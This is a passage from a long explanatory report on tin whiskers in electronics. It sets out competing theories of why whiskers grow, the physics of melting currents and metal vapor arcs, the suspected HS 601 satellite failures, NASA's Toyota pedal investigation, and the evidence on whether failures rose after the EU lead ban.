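A third experiment prevented whiskers but provides little evidence about their cause. Borra, Itapu and Georgiev (2023), in *Sn whisker growth mitigation by using NiO sublayers*, put 100 nanometers of nickel oxide between a copper layer and a tin film. After 12 months the film had no whiskers, while films without the nickel oxide had about 3,495 per square millimeter. If nickel oxide keeps copper out of the tin, both theories can explain this result, the stress account because the compound can't form and the electrostatic theory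 because uneven patches of copper can't charge the surface. The researchers left the explanation open.

They also saw no compound under the whiskers in the unprotected film, which seems to be evidence against the stress account. But at the rates NIST measured, compound should have replaced most of a film that thin within about a month. Either the two metals reacted unusually slowly or the images missed the compound, and it is hard to draw a conclusion without knowing which.

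In *New Theory Explains Mysterious Growth of Metal Strands* (Inside Science, 2014), Henning Leidecker, a NASA physicist who has investigated many whisker failures, said Karpov's mechanism was consistent with the laws of physics and worth exploring. He objected that it did not explain why some metals grow more whiskers than others. Karpov suggests that some metals form charged patches more easily. He mentions that lead suppresses whiskers but does not explain how.

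The Brown clamp experiment is also hard to reconcile with Karpov's charge theory, because whiskers stopped growing almost immediately when the researchers released the pressure. Karpov accepts that stress can help create surface charge, but the charge would have to disappear just as quickly to explain this result. The radiation results suggest that charge can promote whiskers in very thin films on glass, but they do not show that charge causes whiskers on ordinary component finishes. Most of the supporting experiments also come from Karpov's own university.

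Researchers still apply both ideas to other materials. *Inhibition of whisker growth by crafting more decomposition-resistant Ti2SnC MAX phase* (2025) uses the electrostatic theory to interpret whiskers on a tin-containing ceramic, while *Stress-driven whisker formation in lithium metal batteries* (2025) attributes lithium whiskers to stress.

### Why the experiments conflict

Small differences in plating chemistry can change an experiment's result. Moon and colleagues found that 50 parts per million of copper in the plating bath was enough to start whisker growth. Two laboratories could buy the same plating solution, mix it with water of different purity, and reach opposite conclusions about the same finish. Many of the experiments behind the rival theories use tin deposited in a vacuum instead of plated tin. These films are cleaner, but they are often less than a micrometer thick and on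 glass or silicon, unlike the finish on a component.

Stress also has so many possible sources that researchers struggle to study one at a time, according to In Compliance Magazine. An experiment without copper may still involve stress from deposition, and one that adds an electric field may also add heat or moisture.

Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusion if they end a study too early. After six months, the unprotected films in the nickel-oxide study had about 1,850 whiskers per square millimeter, none longer than 2 micrometers. After a year, they had about 600 per square millimeter longer than 5 micrometers, and the longest was about 65 micrometers. A team that stopped at six months could reasonably have reported that the films grew only short, harmless whiskers.

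Small samples can also mislead when whiskers are rare. In the same study, the researchers counted whiskers in ten areas totaling about 0.115 square millimeters. Their unprotected films had so many whiskers that chance cannot explain the difference. But if a coating had 10 whiskers per square millimeter, scattered at random, a search of that size would find none about a third of the time. Real whiskers tend to cluster, which makes a miss more likely. Borra and colleagues note that, of several nominally identical samples, some may have no whiskers and others a great many.

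## How does a whisker disable a satellite?

A tin whisker melts at a few thousandths of an ampere, far too little to blow a fuse. But in a vacuum, a melting whisker can turn into tin vapor that sustains an arc of hundreds of amperes. Engineers think such arcs disabled control computers on eight Hughes HS 601 communications satellites between 1998 and 2006. Four of those satellites were total losses. Nobody could retrieve the failed parts from orbit, so the explanation rests on ground tests and the pattern of the failures.

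### What a whisker can do to a circuit

Courey (2008) lists four ways in which whiskers cause failures: a permanent short, a brief short, loose debris and a metal vapor arc.

A whisker causes a lasting short only if the circuit can't supply enough current to melt it. For example, a 5-volt signal line fed through a 10,000-ohm resistor can supply at most half a milliampere, which is too little to melt a whisker, so a whisker that connects the line to ground will hold the signal close to zero. If the circuit can supply enough current, the whisker melts in less than a millisecond, but the brief short may still reset a computer or trip a breaker.

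Whiskers also break off. A loose one can short conductors far from where it grew, or settle on a lens or a tiny moving part. Brusse describes radio assemblies that failed after about a year because whiskers had fallen from their matte tin lids all over the circuits.

An arc does the most damage, because the current no longer depends on what the whisker itself can carry.

### The melting current

The resistance of a whisker follows from its dimensions:

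R = ρℓ / A

where ρ is the resistivity of tin, ℓ is the whisker's length and A is its cross-sectional area. With a resistivity of 1.15 × 10⁻⁷ ohm-meters, a whisker 1 millimeter long and 2 micrometers thick has a resistance of

(1.15 × 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻³) / (π × (10⁻⁶)²) ≈ 37 ohms

Published resistivities for tin differ by about 5%, so 35 ohms would be an equally good answer. Real whiskers vary much more. Dunn found that some thick whiskers had about five times the normal resistivity, possibly because of internal defects.

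Brusse, Leidecker and Panashchenko (2007), in *Metal Whiskers*, derived the current that melts a whisker in a vacuum. They assumed that both ends stay at room temperature. With no air to cool the whisker, and so little heat lost by radiation that they could ignore it, all the heat from the current has to flow out through the ends. The middle therefore gets hottest. In a steady state, the heat produced at each point equals the heat conducted away:

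k (d²T/dx²) + J²ρ = 0

Here T is the absolute temperature, x is the distance from the middle, k is the thermal conductivity and J is the current per unit area. Good conductors of electricity are also good conductors of heat, and for most metals the two properties are linked by

kρ = LT

where L, the Lorenz number, is about 2.45 × 10⁻⁸ volts squared per kelvin squared. If k is roughly constant, the resistivity rises in proportion to the temperature, and the temperature along the whisker follows a cosine curve:

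T = T_mid cos( I R₀ x / (√L T₀ ℓ) )

I is the current, R₀ is the resistance of the cold whisker and T₀ is room temperature. At either end, x is half the length and T equals T₀. The whisker melts when the temperature in the middle, T_mid, reaches tin's melting point, T_m. Putting in those values and solving for the current gives

I_melt = (2√L T₀ / R₀) arccos(T₀ / T_m)

With room temperature at 293 kelvins and tin's melting point at 505, the current needed to melt a whisker is about 87 millivolts divided by its cold resistance. The 37-ohm whisker melts at about 2.4 milliamperes. A whisker of the same thickness but a tenth as long would have a tenth of the resistance and melt at about 24 milliamperes.

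The voltage needed to melt a whisker, unlike the current, does not depend on its size. Panashchenko puts it at 129 millivolts for tin in a vacuum. This is more than 87 millivolts because the hot whisker has about one and a half times its cold resistance. Almost any power circuit can exceed 129 millivolts, so a whisker that makes good contact with one will melt.

Air carries heat away from a whisker, which raises the current needed to melt it. Skwarek, Illés and colleagues reported in *Electrical characterization of thermal vacuum grown submicron-thick Sn whiskers* (2025) that a whisker can conduct more than three times as much current in air as in a vacuum. If melting were the only effect, whiskers would be less troublesome in space than on the ground, because a smaller current could melt them and clear the short.

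### Why a touching whisker may not conduct

A whisker can touch another conductor without causing a short, because an insulating film, mostly oxide, forms on the whisker and the metal around it within hours of exposure to air. Current flows only when the voltage is high enough to break through the film.

The voltage needed to break down the film on a whisker varies widely. Panashchenko analyzed Courey's measurements of 200 whiskers from Space Shuttle hardware about 19 years old. Half of the films broke down below 4.9 volts, but the values ranged from about 0.06 volts to more than 45. Skwarek and colleagues grew and tested whiskers in a vacuum and still found an average of 10 to 12 volts. However, their samples spent some time in air between growth and testing, so the result does not show how thick a film would form on a whisker that grew and remained in orbit.

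The film can therefore delay a failure for a long time after the whisker has crossed the gap. It protects low-voltage circuits best. By Courey's figures, 5 volts would break through only about half of the films, while 50 volts would break through nearly all of them.

When the film breaks down, the whisker suddenly has several volts across it, many times the voltage needed to melt it. Brusse and colleagues show a whisker that carried no current until the voltage reached about 3 volts and then melted at once. Only resistance elsewhere in the circuit can prevent such melting.

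The same effects make whisker shorts hard to find with an ohmmeter. The meter may apply too little voltage to break the film, or enough to destroy the whisker before the reading appears, so that the test removes the fault without detecting it. Panashchenko reports that ohmmeters detect fewer than 10% of bridging whiskers, and sometimes fewer than 1%.

### From a short to an arc

A whisker weighing a few billionths of a gram can start an arc if the current is high enough to boil it rather than just melt it. The voltage across the gap then strips electrons from the tin atoms, turning the vapor into a plasma, a gas that conducts electricity. The plasma heats the plated metal on both sides of the gap, and the plating gives off more tin vapor, which keeps the arc going.

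Air hinders the formation of a metal vapor arc. Its molecules cool the whisker, obstruct the vapor and absorb energy that would otherwise ionize tin. SMT Magazine's *Likelihood of Metal Vapor Arc by Tin Whiskers* (2012) gives the ionization energy of most gases in air as about 14 electronvolts per molecule, compared with 7.3 for a tin atom. An arc in air goes out without that extra energy.

*Understanding Tin Plasmas* (Mason and Eng, 2007) is the source of two voltages that writers on whiskers often quote for tin arcs, 4 volts in a vacuum and 28 volts in air. Mason and Eng, working at the Aerospace Corporation, melted tin wires 25 to 50 micrometers thick. They tested 28 volts because it was the supply voltage of the Space Shuttle's electronics and there was a dispute over whiskers on *Discovery*. Comparing the two figures is therefore misleading, because 28 volts was not the lowest voltage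 that produced an arc in air. At 28 volts, an arc blew a 10-ampere fuse after 450 milliseconds in nitrogen and after 105 milliseconds in ordinary air. Mason and Eng concluded that 28 volts in air might be as dangerous as a vacuum or worse, since oxygen attacks the metal and releases more tin.

The 4-volt figure also needs some explanation. Keeping a tin plasma alive should take at least 11.7 volts in theory: 7.3 to ionize the tin and 4.4 to pull electrons out of the metal. A 4-volt supply could manage it because the voltage across the gap jumped above the supply voltage when the wire broke. Mason and Eng fitted a formula for the shortest time an arc in a vacuum should last at a supply voltage V:

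duration ≥ 1.5 microseconds × (e^(V/3.2) − e^(1.6/3.2))

This gives about 3 microseconds at 4 volts and about 9.5 milliseconds at 28 volts. Three microseconds could upset a logic chip but would be unlikely to blow a fuse. The higher voltages matter more for a satellite's power supply.

The wires in these experiments were much thicker than most whiskers. Researchers at the University of Maryland repeated the test with real whiskers, using silver paint to glue them between tin-plated copper electrodes connected to lead-acid batteries. SMT Magazine reports that they ran the test at sea-level pressure and at about a tenth of that. At 50 volts and sea-level pressure, one arc went out after 91 microseconds. At the lower pressure, another spread along the gap and melted the copper under the tin, which takes more than 1,083 °C. This is better evidence for the effect of pressure than the 4-volt and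 28-volt figures, because the researchers used the same apparatus at both pressures.

The best predictor of an arc was the current that the battery could in principle drive through the cold whisker, which is the voltage divided by the total resistance. Arcs formed above about 3 amperes at sea-level pressure and above about 2 at the lower pressure. No whisker with a resistance over 30 ohms produced one. At 50 volts, the current through the 37-ohm whisker would be about 1.4 amperes, so it would probably melt without arcing. A whisker of the same length but 3 micrometers thick has a resistance of about 16 ohms and would exceed both thresholds. A small difference in thickness can therefore determine whether a whisker causes a glitch or a fire. The thresholds may be lower still in orbit, where the pressure is millions of times lower than in the Maryland chamber.

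Arcs are harder to sustain across wider gaps. According to Panashchenko, an arc across a few tens of micrometers needs only 12 to 14 volts and a few tenths of an ampere. With metal filaments 5 millimeters long, NASA needed about 75 volts and more than 30 amperes to sustain an arc, even at low pressure.

### The HS 601 failures

Hughes's HS 601 was the most popular large satellite model of the 1990s. In August 1998, 35 were in orbit and 30 more were on order or awaiting launch. Each carried two spacecraft control processors, computers that kept the satellite pointed at Earth and its solar panels pointed at the Sun. One ran the satellite and the other was a backup.

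A relay, an electrically operated switch, turned each processor on and off. Its terminals were at the supply voltage, its metal case was grounded, and both had a tin finish. Panashchenko notes that the specification called for more than 3% lead in that finish, but that the supplier delivered pure tin. A whisker that grew from a terminal to the case would short the power supply to ground.

NASA's *Whisker Failures* lists these cases:

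| Satellite | Launch | First processor failure | Second processor failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy VII | 27 October 1992 | 13 June 1998 | 22 November 2000 |
| Galaxy IV | 24 June 1993 | Not caused by whiskers; no date given | 19 May 1998 |
| Solidaridad 1 | 19 November 1993 | 28 April 1999 | 27 August 2000 |
| Galaxy IIIR | 15 December 1995 | 21 April 2001 | 15 January 2006 |
| Optus B1 | 13 August 1992 | 21 May 2005 | None listed |
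| DBS-1 | 17 December 1993 | 4 July 1998 | None listed |
| PAS-4 | 3 August 1995 | Third quarter of 1998 | None listed |
| DirecTV 3 | 9 June 1995 | 4 May 2002 | None listed |

NASA attributes eleven of these twelve processor failures to whiskers. They came between three and nearly thirteen years after launch. All eight satellites were in orbit more than ten years before the European restriction on lead took effect, so the law did not cause the failures.

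The journalist Tim Furniss dated the end of Galaxy VII to 25 November 2000, but Spaceflight Now reported that it happened on a Wednesday, which fits NASA's date.

Losing one processor did little immediate harm. When Galaxy IIIR's first processor failed, the satellite switched to the backup automatically, and only some of its channels were temporarily interrupted. Galaxy VII was lost when its second processor also failed. According to Furniss, it could no longer hold its position without a processor, so its solar panels no longer faced the Sun and its power drained away.

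### Galaxy IV and the pagers

Galaxy IV was the first HS 601 to fail completely while in service, and the only one whose loss most people noticed. It stopped working at about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 19 May 1998. Carlowicz (2002) reports in *Storms from the Sun* that 80 to 90% of North American pagers lost service. The outage affected at least 40 million people, including doctors waiting for emergency calls.

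National Public Radio's stations went silent for several minutes during its evening news program before engineers found other routes for the broadcast. CBS also lost signals, and several airlines lost some of the weather data they used to plan flights.

So much depended on Galaxy IV because it could reach the whole United States from above Kansas, and pagers use so little capacity that most of the paging industry could fit on it. Paging companies, however, provided only 1 to 2% of the revenue of the satellite's owner, PanAmSat, according to RCR Wireless' *Hughes' Lessons Learned in '98 Could Mean Better Satellites to Come*. PanAmSat moved another satellite into Galaxy IV's position, and most customers had service again within days.

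Accounts of the two processor failures on Galaxy IV seem to conflict. NASA attributes the second failure to whiskers, but not the first, while Carlowicz says whiskers disabled the main processor and something else disabled the backup. Both can be right if the backup had failed unnoticed before 19 May, since the main processor would then have been the second to fail. On 20 May, PanAmSat's chief technology officer said only that the automatic switch to the backup had also failed, as quoted in RF Current's *Galaxy 4 Malfunctions* (1998).

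### How strong is the case for whiskers?

Hughes did not suspect whiskers at first. After Galaxy VII and DBS-1 had each lost a processor, the company told Furniss that it had found no common cause. Energy Daily's *HS 601 Satellite Launches Ready To Resume* (1998) reports that by 11 August 1998 the company had publicly named shorts involving tin-plated relays as the "most likely cause" of one processor failure on each of three satellites. Investigators had established that all three processors had suffered a short that blew fuses.

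A whisker melts at milliamperes, while a fuse on a power line blows at amperes, so a whisker could not have caused the blown fuses without starting an arc. The whisker explanation therefore depends on whether whiskers start arcs in a vacuum.

Engineers had shown that a whisker can start an arc before most of the satellites were launched. *Assessment of an Electrical Shorting and Metal Vapor Arcing Potential* (Han, 2012) reviews two reports from 1992. In one, D. H. Van Westerhuyzen and colleagues investigated a 30-volt relay that had blown 10-ampere fuses during a test in a vacuum chamber. Whiskers had grown between its terminals and its case, the same path that Hughes later proposed. The team tried to reproduce the arc using fine gold wires. They failed with a laboratory power supply and capacitors, but lead-acid batteries produced an arc of about 250 amperes that lasted 12 to 14 milliseconds.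 Satellites also carry batteries, which can deliver a very large current for a short time.

In the other report, J. H. Richardson and B. R. Lasley found that arcs formed at more than 13 volts if the circuit could supply at least 15 amperes and the pressure was below about a fifth of an atmosphere. A satellite's power supply can meet all these conditions. NASA warned in 1998 that certain relays were a particular risk because they ran at 20 to 50 volts and had tin-plated surfaces about 1.5 millimeters apart.

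An accident in about 2001 showed that real whiskers can start an arc across a gap of roughly that size. Brusse describes a vacuum test of space hardware in which zinc whiskers bridged a 1.1-millimeter gap between a power rail and an aluminum chassis. The arc lasted 4.7 seconds, melted most of the rail and stopped only after pairs of 20-ampere fuses blew on eleven circuit boards.

These tests show that whiskers could have caused the failures, but it is harder to establish that they did. Hughes inferred the cause from laboratory tests of components and continued to check manufacturing records and photographs to find out which other satellites were at risk. It did not have to publish its investigation, and outsiders have never been able to check it. A whisker was also unlikely to do this damage. According to Hughes, the relay had to have pure tin, a gap in its protective coating and a grounded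 case, and the whisker had to grow long enough in the right direction.

In October 1998 the space scientists Daniel Baker, Geoff Reeves and Joe Allen argued instead that the Sun had disabled Galaxy IV. A series of solar eruptions had filled the space around Earth with high-energy electrons for more than three weeks before the failure. Such electrons can lodge in the insulation around a satellite's wiring and build up charge until a spark jumps. Other satellites had trouble in the same weeks, though Baker called the evidence circumstantial. Carlowicz points out that Hughes had a financial reason to prefer an engineering fault, which insurance would cover and a new design could fix.

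The solar explanation is more plausible for one satellite than for eight. A storm in May 1998 cannot explain failures in 2005 and 2006, and it is not clear why space weather in general would repeatedly disable the same unit in the same model. Whiskers explain both the repetition and the long delays. Hughes also said in 1998 that it had switched to improved relays several years earlier, and NASA's list contains no HS 601 launched after 1995. This is roughly what we would expect if the old relays were to blame, although the list covers only failures that became public. Furniss did mention a processor fault on PAS-5, a newer version of the HS 601, but Hughes would not comment on it, and NASA instead lists PAS-4 at about the same time.

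The two explanations are compatible. Allen suggested that a whisker might narrow the gap between two conductors and that a charged environment might then make a spark jump across it, but nobody can test this for Galaxy IV.

Whiskers very probably explain why so many HS 601 processors failed, but the evidence is weaker for any one of them. Engineers close to the case therefore called the failures "suspected", as Kadesch (2000) did at NASA and Brusse still did in 2006. Later writers have been less careful, and Skwarek and colleagues treat six total or partial satellite losses as established whisker failures.

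### Why the backups failed too

When Hughes announced its findings, it said the probability of losing both processors on one satellite was "very low". Within eight years, three satellites had lost both, apparently to whiskers. Leaving out Galaxy IV, seven satellites lost a first processor to whiskers, and three of those seven later lost the second.

A backup gives the most protection when its failures are independent of the main unit's. The two processors on an HS 601 had the same kind of relay with the same pure tin finish and had spent the same number of years in orbit. Whiskers grow without power, so leaving the backup switched off did not prevent them. In December 1998, RCR Wireless reported, the president of Hughes Electronics acknowledged that a design flaw and a flaw in how the relay was installed could disable both processors under certain conditions.

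If a satellite's two processors share a weakness, treating their failures as independent can greatly underestimate the chance of losing both. Suppose, for example, that one satellite in five has bare pure tin on its relays, that each processor on those satellites has an even chance of failing, and that no others fail. Across the whole fleet, one processor in ten fails. An engineer who assumed that failures were independent would multiply one tenth by one tenth and expect one satellite in a hundred to lose both processors. The true figure is one in twenty, because the failures are concentrated on the satellites with pure tin on their relays, and one in four of those loses both.

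For the same reason, the first failure on a satellite showed that the satellite probably had the faulty finish, so its onboard backup was more likely to fail than the fleet's average record suggested.

The backups still kept Solidaridad 1 going for another 16 months, Galaxy VII for nearly two and a half years and Galaxy IIIR for almost five. By the time Galaxy VII failed, a newer satellite had taken over its position, and none of PanAmSat's full-time customers lost service.

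According to Kadesch, a NASA program learned in December 1998 that it had installed the same vulnerable type of relay as the satellite manufacturer.

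## Did whisker failures increase after lead was removed?

Nobody knows whether whisker failures became more common after the July 2006 ban, because nobody seems to have published a count covering the years before and after it. The best-known failures all came before the ban. Component makers have since shipped enormous numbers of parts with lead-free finishes, but investigators have publicly documented only a few whisker failures, and the most thoroughly studied of these was in a car part made before the ban. A large rise in everyday electronics therefore looks unlikely. A smaller rise, or one confined to equipment that stays in service for decades, could easily have gone unnoticed.

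### Failures before the ban

In April 2006, Brusse and Henning Leidecker gave NASA's space shuttle managers a list of publicly reported whisker failures going back to 1946. From 1986 onward, it has 39 entries that it attributes specifically to tin whiskers:

| Period | HS 601 satellites | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1989 | 0 | 5 |
| 1990–1999 | 5 | 6 |
| 2000–early 2006 | 6 | 17 |

Whisker failures, not counting those on satellites, were more than four times as frequent per year after 2000 as in the 1990s. The entire increase came before the European restriction on lead took effect.

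Preparations for the ban may have contributed, since some manufacturers were already moving to pure tin. But several of the failed parts were old. In 1999 the control-equipment maker Foxboro asked customers to replace certain relays made between early 1977 and the end of 1993. Three of them had closed without a control signal at an overseas power company, setting off false alarms that shut down a plant. In 2005, radio collectors found whiskers causing short circuits inside transistors made around 1960.

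Greater attention probably explains much of the rise. The satellite failures of 1998 had made whiskers well known among engineers. The NASA group was also only beginning to hear from nuclear plants and radio enthusiasts, who had been exchanging reports among themselves.

Whiskers caused several kinds of failure on the ground. In 1986, whiskers broke loose inside the radar of US Air Force F-15 fighters and fell into the circuitry. Evertiq's *Examples of tin-whiskers failures* adds that the fault could vanish when vibration moved the whiskers. That year, the US Food and Drug Administration also recalled a make of pacemaker. According to SMT007 Magazine's *Growing Tin and Other Dangerous Whiskers*, whiskers had connected a crystal to its metal case, which stopped the pacemaker's output completely. The 2006 list also includes six missile programs.

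Nuclear plants have the best records of whisker failures. NASA's *Tin (and Other Metal) Whisker Induced Failures* reproduces a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission table of six whisker events at American plants between 1987 and 2005, four of which shut down a reactor. The last was at Millstone in Connecticut on 17 April 2005. A whisker had grown from a diode to a nearby track on a circuit board, causing the protection system to respond to a false signal that steam pressure had dropped.

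NASA updated that web page on 27 April 2026, but it lists no dated failure after 2006. It omits even a Toyota pedal that NASA's own whisker specialists took apart in 2010. NASA evidently stopped keeping the page as a running record long ago, so the lack of later entries is not evidence that failures stopped.

### How pure tin got into these parts

No law had required these manufacturers to use pure tin, but most were free to choose it, and many buyers did not ask about the finish. In 2000 the connector maker AMP wrote that it rarely specified pure tin, because of whiskers, and preferred tin with 7% lead. AMP was responding to whiskers on tin-plated connector pins in industrial relays.

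Other buyers also prohibited pure tin but received it anyway, as Hughes did with its satellite relays. A specification therefore protects buyers only if they also check the parts they receive. Brusse and Leidecker describe another relay that had pure tin inside, even though it was bought to a US military specification that prohibited this. A whisker started a metal vapor arc that wrecked the relay in ordinary air.

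Evertiq reports that in 2006 faulty electronics pointed an engine of the space shuttle *Endeavour* in the wrong direction during a test. Engineers then found millions of whiskers, some of them 25 millimeters long. NASA had approved the pure-tin parts before it began to require lead.

The date of a failure is a poor guide to whether the EU's lead ban caused it. A relay plated with pure tin in 1993 could fail in 2010 for reasons unrelated to the ban. A manufacturer that switched early to meet the deadline could have had failures in 2005, before the ban took effect, that it would otherwise have avoided. To connect a failure with the ban, an investigator has to know when the part was plated and why the manufacturer chose that finish.

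### Toyota's accelerator pedals

Toyota recalled more than 14 million vehicles after drivers reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves. The company blamed sticking pedals and floor mats, but some engineers suspected the electronic throttle. In 2010 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA to investigate.

In these cars, no cable connects the accelerator pedal to the engine. Two sensors in the pedal each send a voltage to the engine computer, which compares them. If the difference between the voltages is wrong, the computer stores a trouble code, turns on a warning light and limits the throttle. In Camrys from the 2002 to 2006 model years, the pedal sensors were potentiometers, a kind of variable resistor.

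The whisker evidence came mainly from an accelerator pedal assembly that one driver had kept. In November 2009, her 2003 Camry, with about 82,000 miles on it, failed to respond to the pedal and then jerked forward so hard that she had to brake. A mechanic replaced the assembly, and NHTSA later obtained the original.

NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) reports that a whisker 1.9 millimeters long inside the pedal connected the outputs of the two sensors, with a resistance of about 248 ohms. Another, at least 1.5 millimeters long, was growing from a 5-volt terminal next to one of the outputs but had not touched anything. *Electrical Failure of an Accelerator Pedal Position Sensor* (2011), by Leidecker, Panashchenko and Brusse, who examined the pedal, reports that the copper leads had 2 micrometers of pure tin on them, with no layer of another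 metal underneath and no protective coating on top. They counted 17 whiskers longer than 50 micrometers.

NASA inspected five potentiometer pedals and two of the newer type that replaced them. The report gives the number of potentiometer pedals with whiskers as three in one passage, but another passage mentions three besides the failed one, which would make four. Whiskers were evidently common in this design, although only one of the inspected pedals had failed because of them. Leidecker and colleagues note that NHTSA found at least two more whisker failures in similar sensors when it analyzed warranty returns.

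The short explained the driver's complaint well. NASA reproduced it on a 2005 Camry. If the short appeared while the car was moving, the computer detected it and limited the throttle. After a restart, a quick press on the pedal still produced only limited power, but a slow press made the throttle jump open by up to 15 degrees, and pressing further could open it completely. In every test, releasing the pedal closed the throttle, and the brakes worked.

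Tin whiskers did not explain the complaints of unintended acceleration in the cars NASA studied. More than half of the complaints described the throttle opening more than 25 degrees with no known cause, and investigators usually found no fault afterward. NASA concluded that two faults would have to produce the same signals as a pressed pedal to open the throttle that far without setting a trouble code.

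Six wires matter in the pedal, so a simple fault can break one of them or join two of them in 21 different ways. In most of the scenarios that NASA considered, only two of the 21 would work, and both faults had to be of this kind. They also needed the right resistances, because only about 7% of the possible pairs of sensor voltages correspond to a large throttle opening. If all the possibilities were equally likely, the share of double faults that met these conditions would be

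(2/21)² × 0.07 ≈ 0.0006

or about one in 1,600. In most scenarios the two faults also had to occur within half a second of each other. Nearly all the other combinations, and most single faults, would leave a trouble code. If shorts had caused the runaway cars, such codes should have outnumbered the complaints many times over. NASA found 348 relevant codes in the warranty data and 540 complaints that electronics might have caused.

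This argument is strong but not conclusive, because two whiskers in the same pedal are not independent. The failed pedal already had one short and a second whisker growing toward another terminal. NASA accepted that a car with one undetected short might be vulnerable to a particular second fault. NHTSA looked for this combination of faults in data from 188 cars whose owners had complained and found no proof that it had occurred.

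NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but added that failing to find proof did not mean they could never cause one. The U.S. Department of Transportation reported that the investigators had identified no electronic cause. Ray LaHood, who headed the department, went further and said there was no electronic cause, "Period," according to Design News' *Tin Whiskers Again Cited as Potential Problem for Toyotas*. Senator Charles Grassley reopened the argument in 2012, citing Leidecker's work on the pedal. Neither man's position follows from the evidence. The pedal proves that whiskers made at least one Camry dangerous to drive, but it does not explain the runaway cars.

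The ban did not contribute to this pedal's failure. The pedal was in a 2003 model sold in the United States, and Europe regulates lead in cars under separate rules. The European Commission's *Adaptation to scientific and technical progress of Annex II ELV & RoHS* (2010), a review of exemptions from those rules, still lists whisker growth on lead-free tin among the arguments for keeping lead.

Toyota's newer parts were, if anything, better protected. One of the two pedal designs used from 2007 sealed its circuit in solid plastic. The other had tin-lead solder, a coating with some gaps, and more space between the two outputs. A 2007 engine computer with lead-free solder had no whiskers, but a 2008 Toyota Tundra's engine computer had whiskers on its connector, despite a layer of nickel under the tin. These are single units, too few to show a trend.

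### Swatch and other reported cases

There seems to be no primary source for a Swatch recall, the most repeated story about the effects of the ban, so it should count as unsupported. The Swiss watchmaker supposedly had to recall a huge number of watches at enormous cost.

The story had reached a wide audience by 3 April 2008, when the British newspaper *The Guardian* published an article by Kurt Jacobsen that listed "a huge batch of Swatch watches" alongside the Millstone shutdown. N_Cook, in *Lead free solder*, copied the article to an electronics forum. Laura Turbini gave the most detailed account two years later in her column for SMT007 Magazine. She wrote that Swatch began full lead-free production in 2005, and that by January 2006 it had found whiskers on 30% of the quartz oscillators in its watches and 5% of its products had failed. If whiskers caused all those failures, roughly one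 in six affected oscillators caused a watch to fail. Turbini did not mention a recall or a cost. She gave sources for her satellite and reactor examples but none for Swatch.

A blog post from before the ban took effect supports part of her account. In *People Still Not Getting the Purpose of RoHS*, written for the solder maker Indium, Dr. Ron discussed an article reporting that Swatch had applied for an exemption because of whiskers. He did not mention a recall either. Turbini adds that Swatch received its exemption. The whisker exemption the Commission granted in October 2006 covered fine-pitch finishes in general, so Swatch may have benefited from it without getting one of its own.

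Seiko (2006) announced in August that all its quartz watches complied with the new limits. The company could evidently make lead-free quartz watches, but a compliance notice cannot show how well they aged.

If Turbini's figures are right, Swatch is the clearest known example of a whisker problem caused by the law. The failure would also have happened before July 2006, because the company switched early.

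Many sources say that whiskers have returned, but few give examples. *Solving the Tin Whiskers Dilemma* (2015), from the US defense information center HDIAC, reports that researchers were seeing whisker failures again after lead was removed. It quotes an official at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant who said "we're experiencing tin whiskering", but it identifies no failed product. The plant had just begun developing a remedy, so its staff had a reason to describe the problem as serious. They may also have known of cases they could not discuss.

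### Evidence that failures are rare

Pecht, Osterman and colleagues (2025), in *How the Risk of Tin Whiskers Affects Design Decisions*, argue that two decades of lead-free electronics have shown the risk to be very low. Makers of consumer products have found so little evidence of whisker failures that they generally take no special precautions. Carmakers and the oil and gas industry, which expect equipment to last 10 to 20 years, also use ordinary parts with pure tin finishes if the parts pass JESD201, the electronics industry's whisker test.

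Murata, a Japanese maker of ceramic capacitors, said in 2023 that it had shipped more than 2 trillion products without a failure caused by tin whiskers.

If Murata heard about every failure, zero failures among 2 trillion parts would mean, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1.5 per trillion. But Murata hears about a failure only if somebody notices that a device has failed, traces the fault to one capacitor among hundreds, finds the whisker under a microscope and tells the manufacturer. Few people do this for a phone. If only one whisker failure in 100,000 reached Murata, zero reports would be compatible with about 300,000 real failures. That is still only one for every 6.7 million capacitors, or one for every 6,700 products if each product contained a thousand of them.

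Murata's statement therefore can't be used to count failures, but it is reasonable evidence that the company's capacitors seldom fail because of whiskers. That evidence does not apply to every tin finish. Capacitor makers commonly put nickel under the tin, which keeps copper out of it, whereas Toyota's pedal leads had tin directly on copper. Ceramic capacitors can still fail this way, and the 2006 list includes a whisker failure on some in 2001. Murata also cited laboratory tests, but it used only three samples in each condition. With three passes, a failure rate as high as 63% can't be ruled out at the same level of confidence.

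The second number is an estimate by Pecht and colleagues that a typical personal computer's motherboard has a less than 0.03% risk of whisker failure. They took it from a 2017 conference paper that two of them helped write. Their 2025 article does not explain the method or give the period the risk covers.

Even if the estimate is correct, a 0.03% risk matters in some systems. It allows up to 300 failures per million boards. In a home computer, worn connectors and cracked solder joints are much more likely to cause trouble. But a system with 300 such boards, each with a 0.03% risk, would have about a 9% chance of at least one whisker failure.

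An earlier paper from the same research center at the University of Maryland, *Tin Whisker Analysis of Toyota's Electronic Throttle Controls* (Sood, Osterman and Pecht, 2011), reported whiskers in Toyota's pedal assemblies. The center estimated the chance of a short at 140 per million, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *CALCE Prediction of Potential Failures Risks in Toyota Vehicles Confirmed by NASA*. That is less than half of the upper limit for the motherboard, yet it was treated as a warning and the motherboard figure as reassurance, mostly because a failure has different consequences in each part.

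Millions of early lead-free products also worked well. Dr. Ron pointed out in 2006 that Motorola had sold more than 120 million lead-free phones since 2001, with reliability at least as good as before. Indium supplied the solder paste for them, so he was not neutral, but a serious defect in that many phones would have been hard to hide. Oliver, a reader of the blog, replied that his industrial customers expected equipment to last more than ten years, and that tin-plated component legs could still grow whiskers even if he kept using tin-lead solder.

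### Why failures may go unrecorded

Some tin whiskers vaporize when they cause a short, which destroys evidence of the cause. In a case that Westinghouse described to nuclear plants in 2002, a 48-volt power supply shut itself off. Technicians replaced it and sent it to a laboratory, where it worked normally. A closer inspection found tin whiskers on the cases of two variable resistors. One whisker had presumably connected the cases, triggered the shutdown and vaporized. Without that inspection, the laboratory would have recorded that it found no fault, and the unit would have gone back into service.

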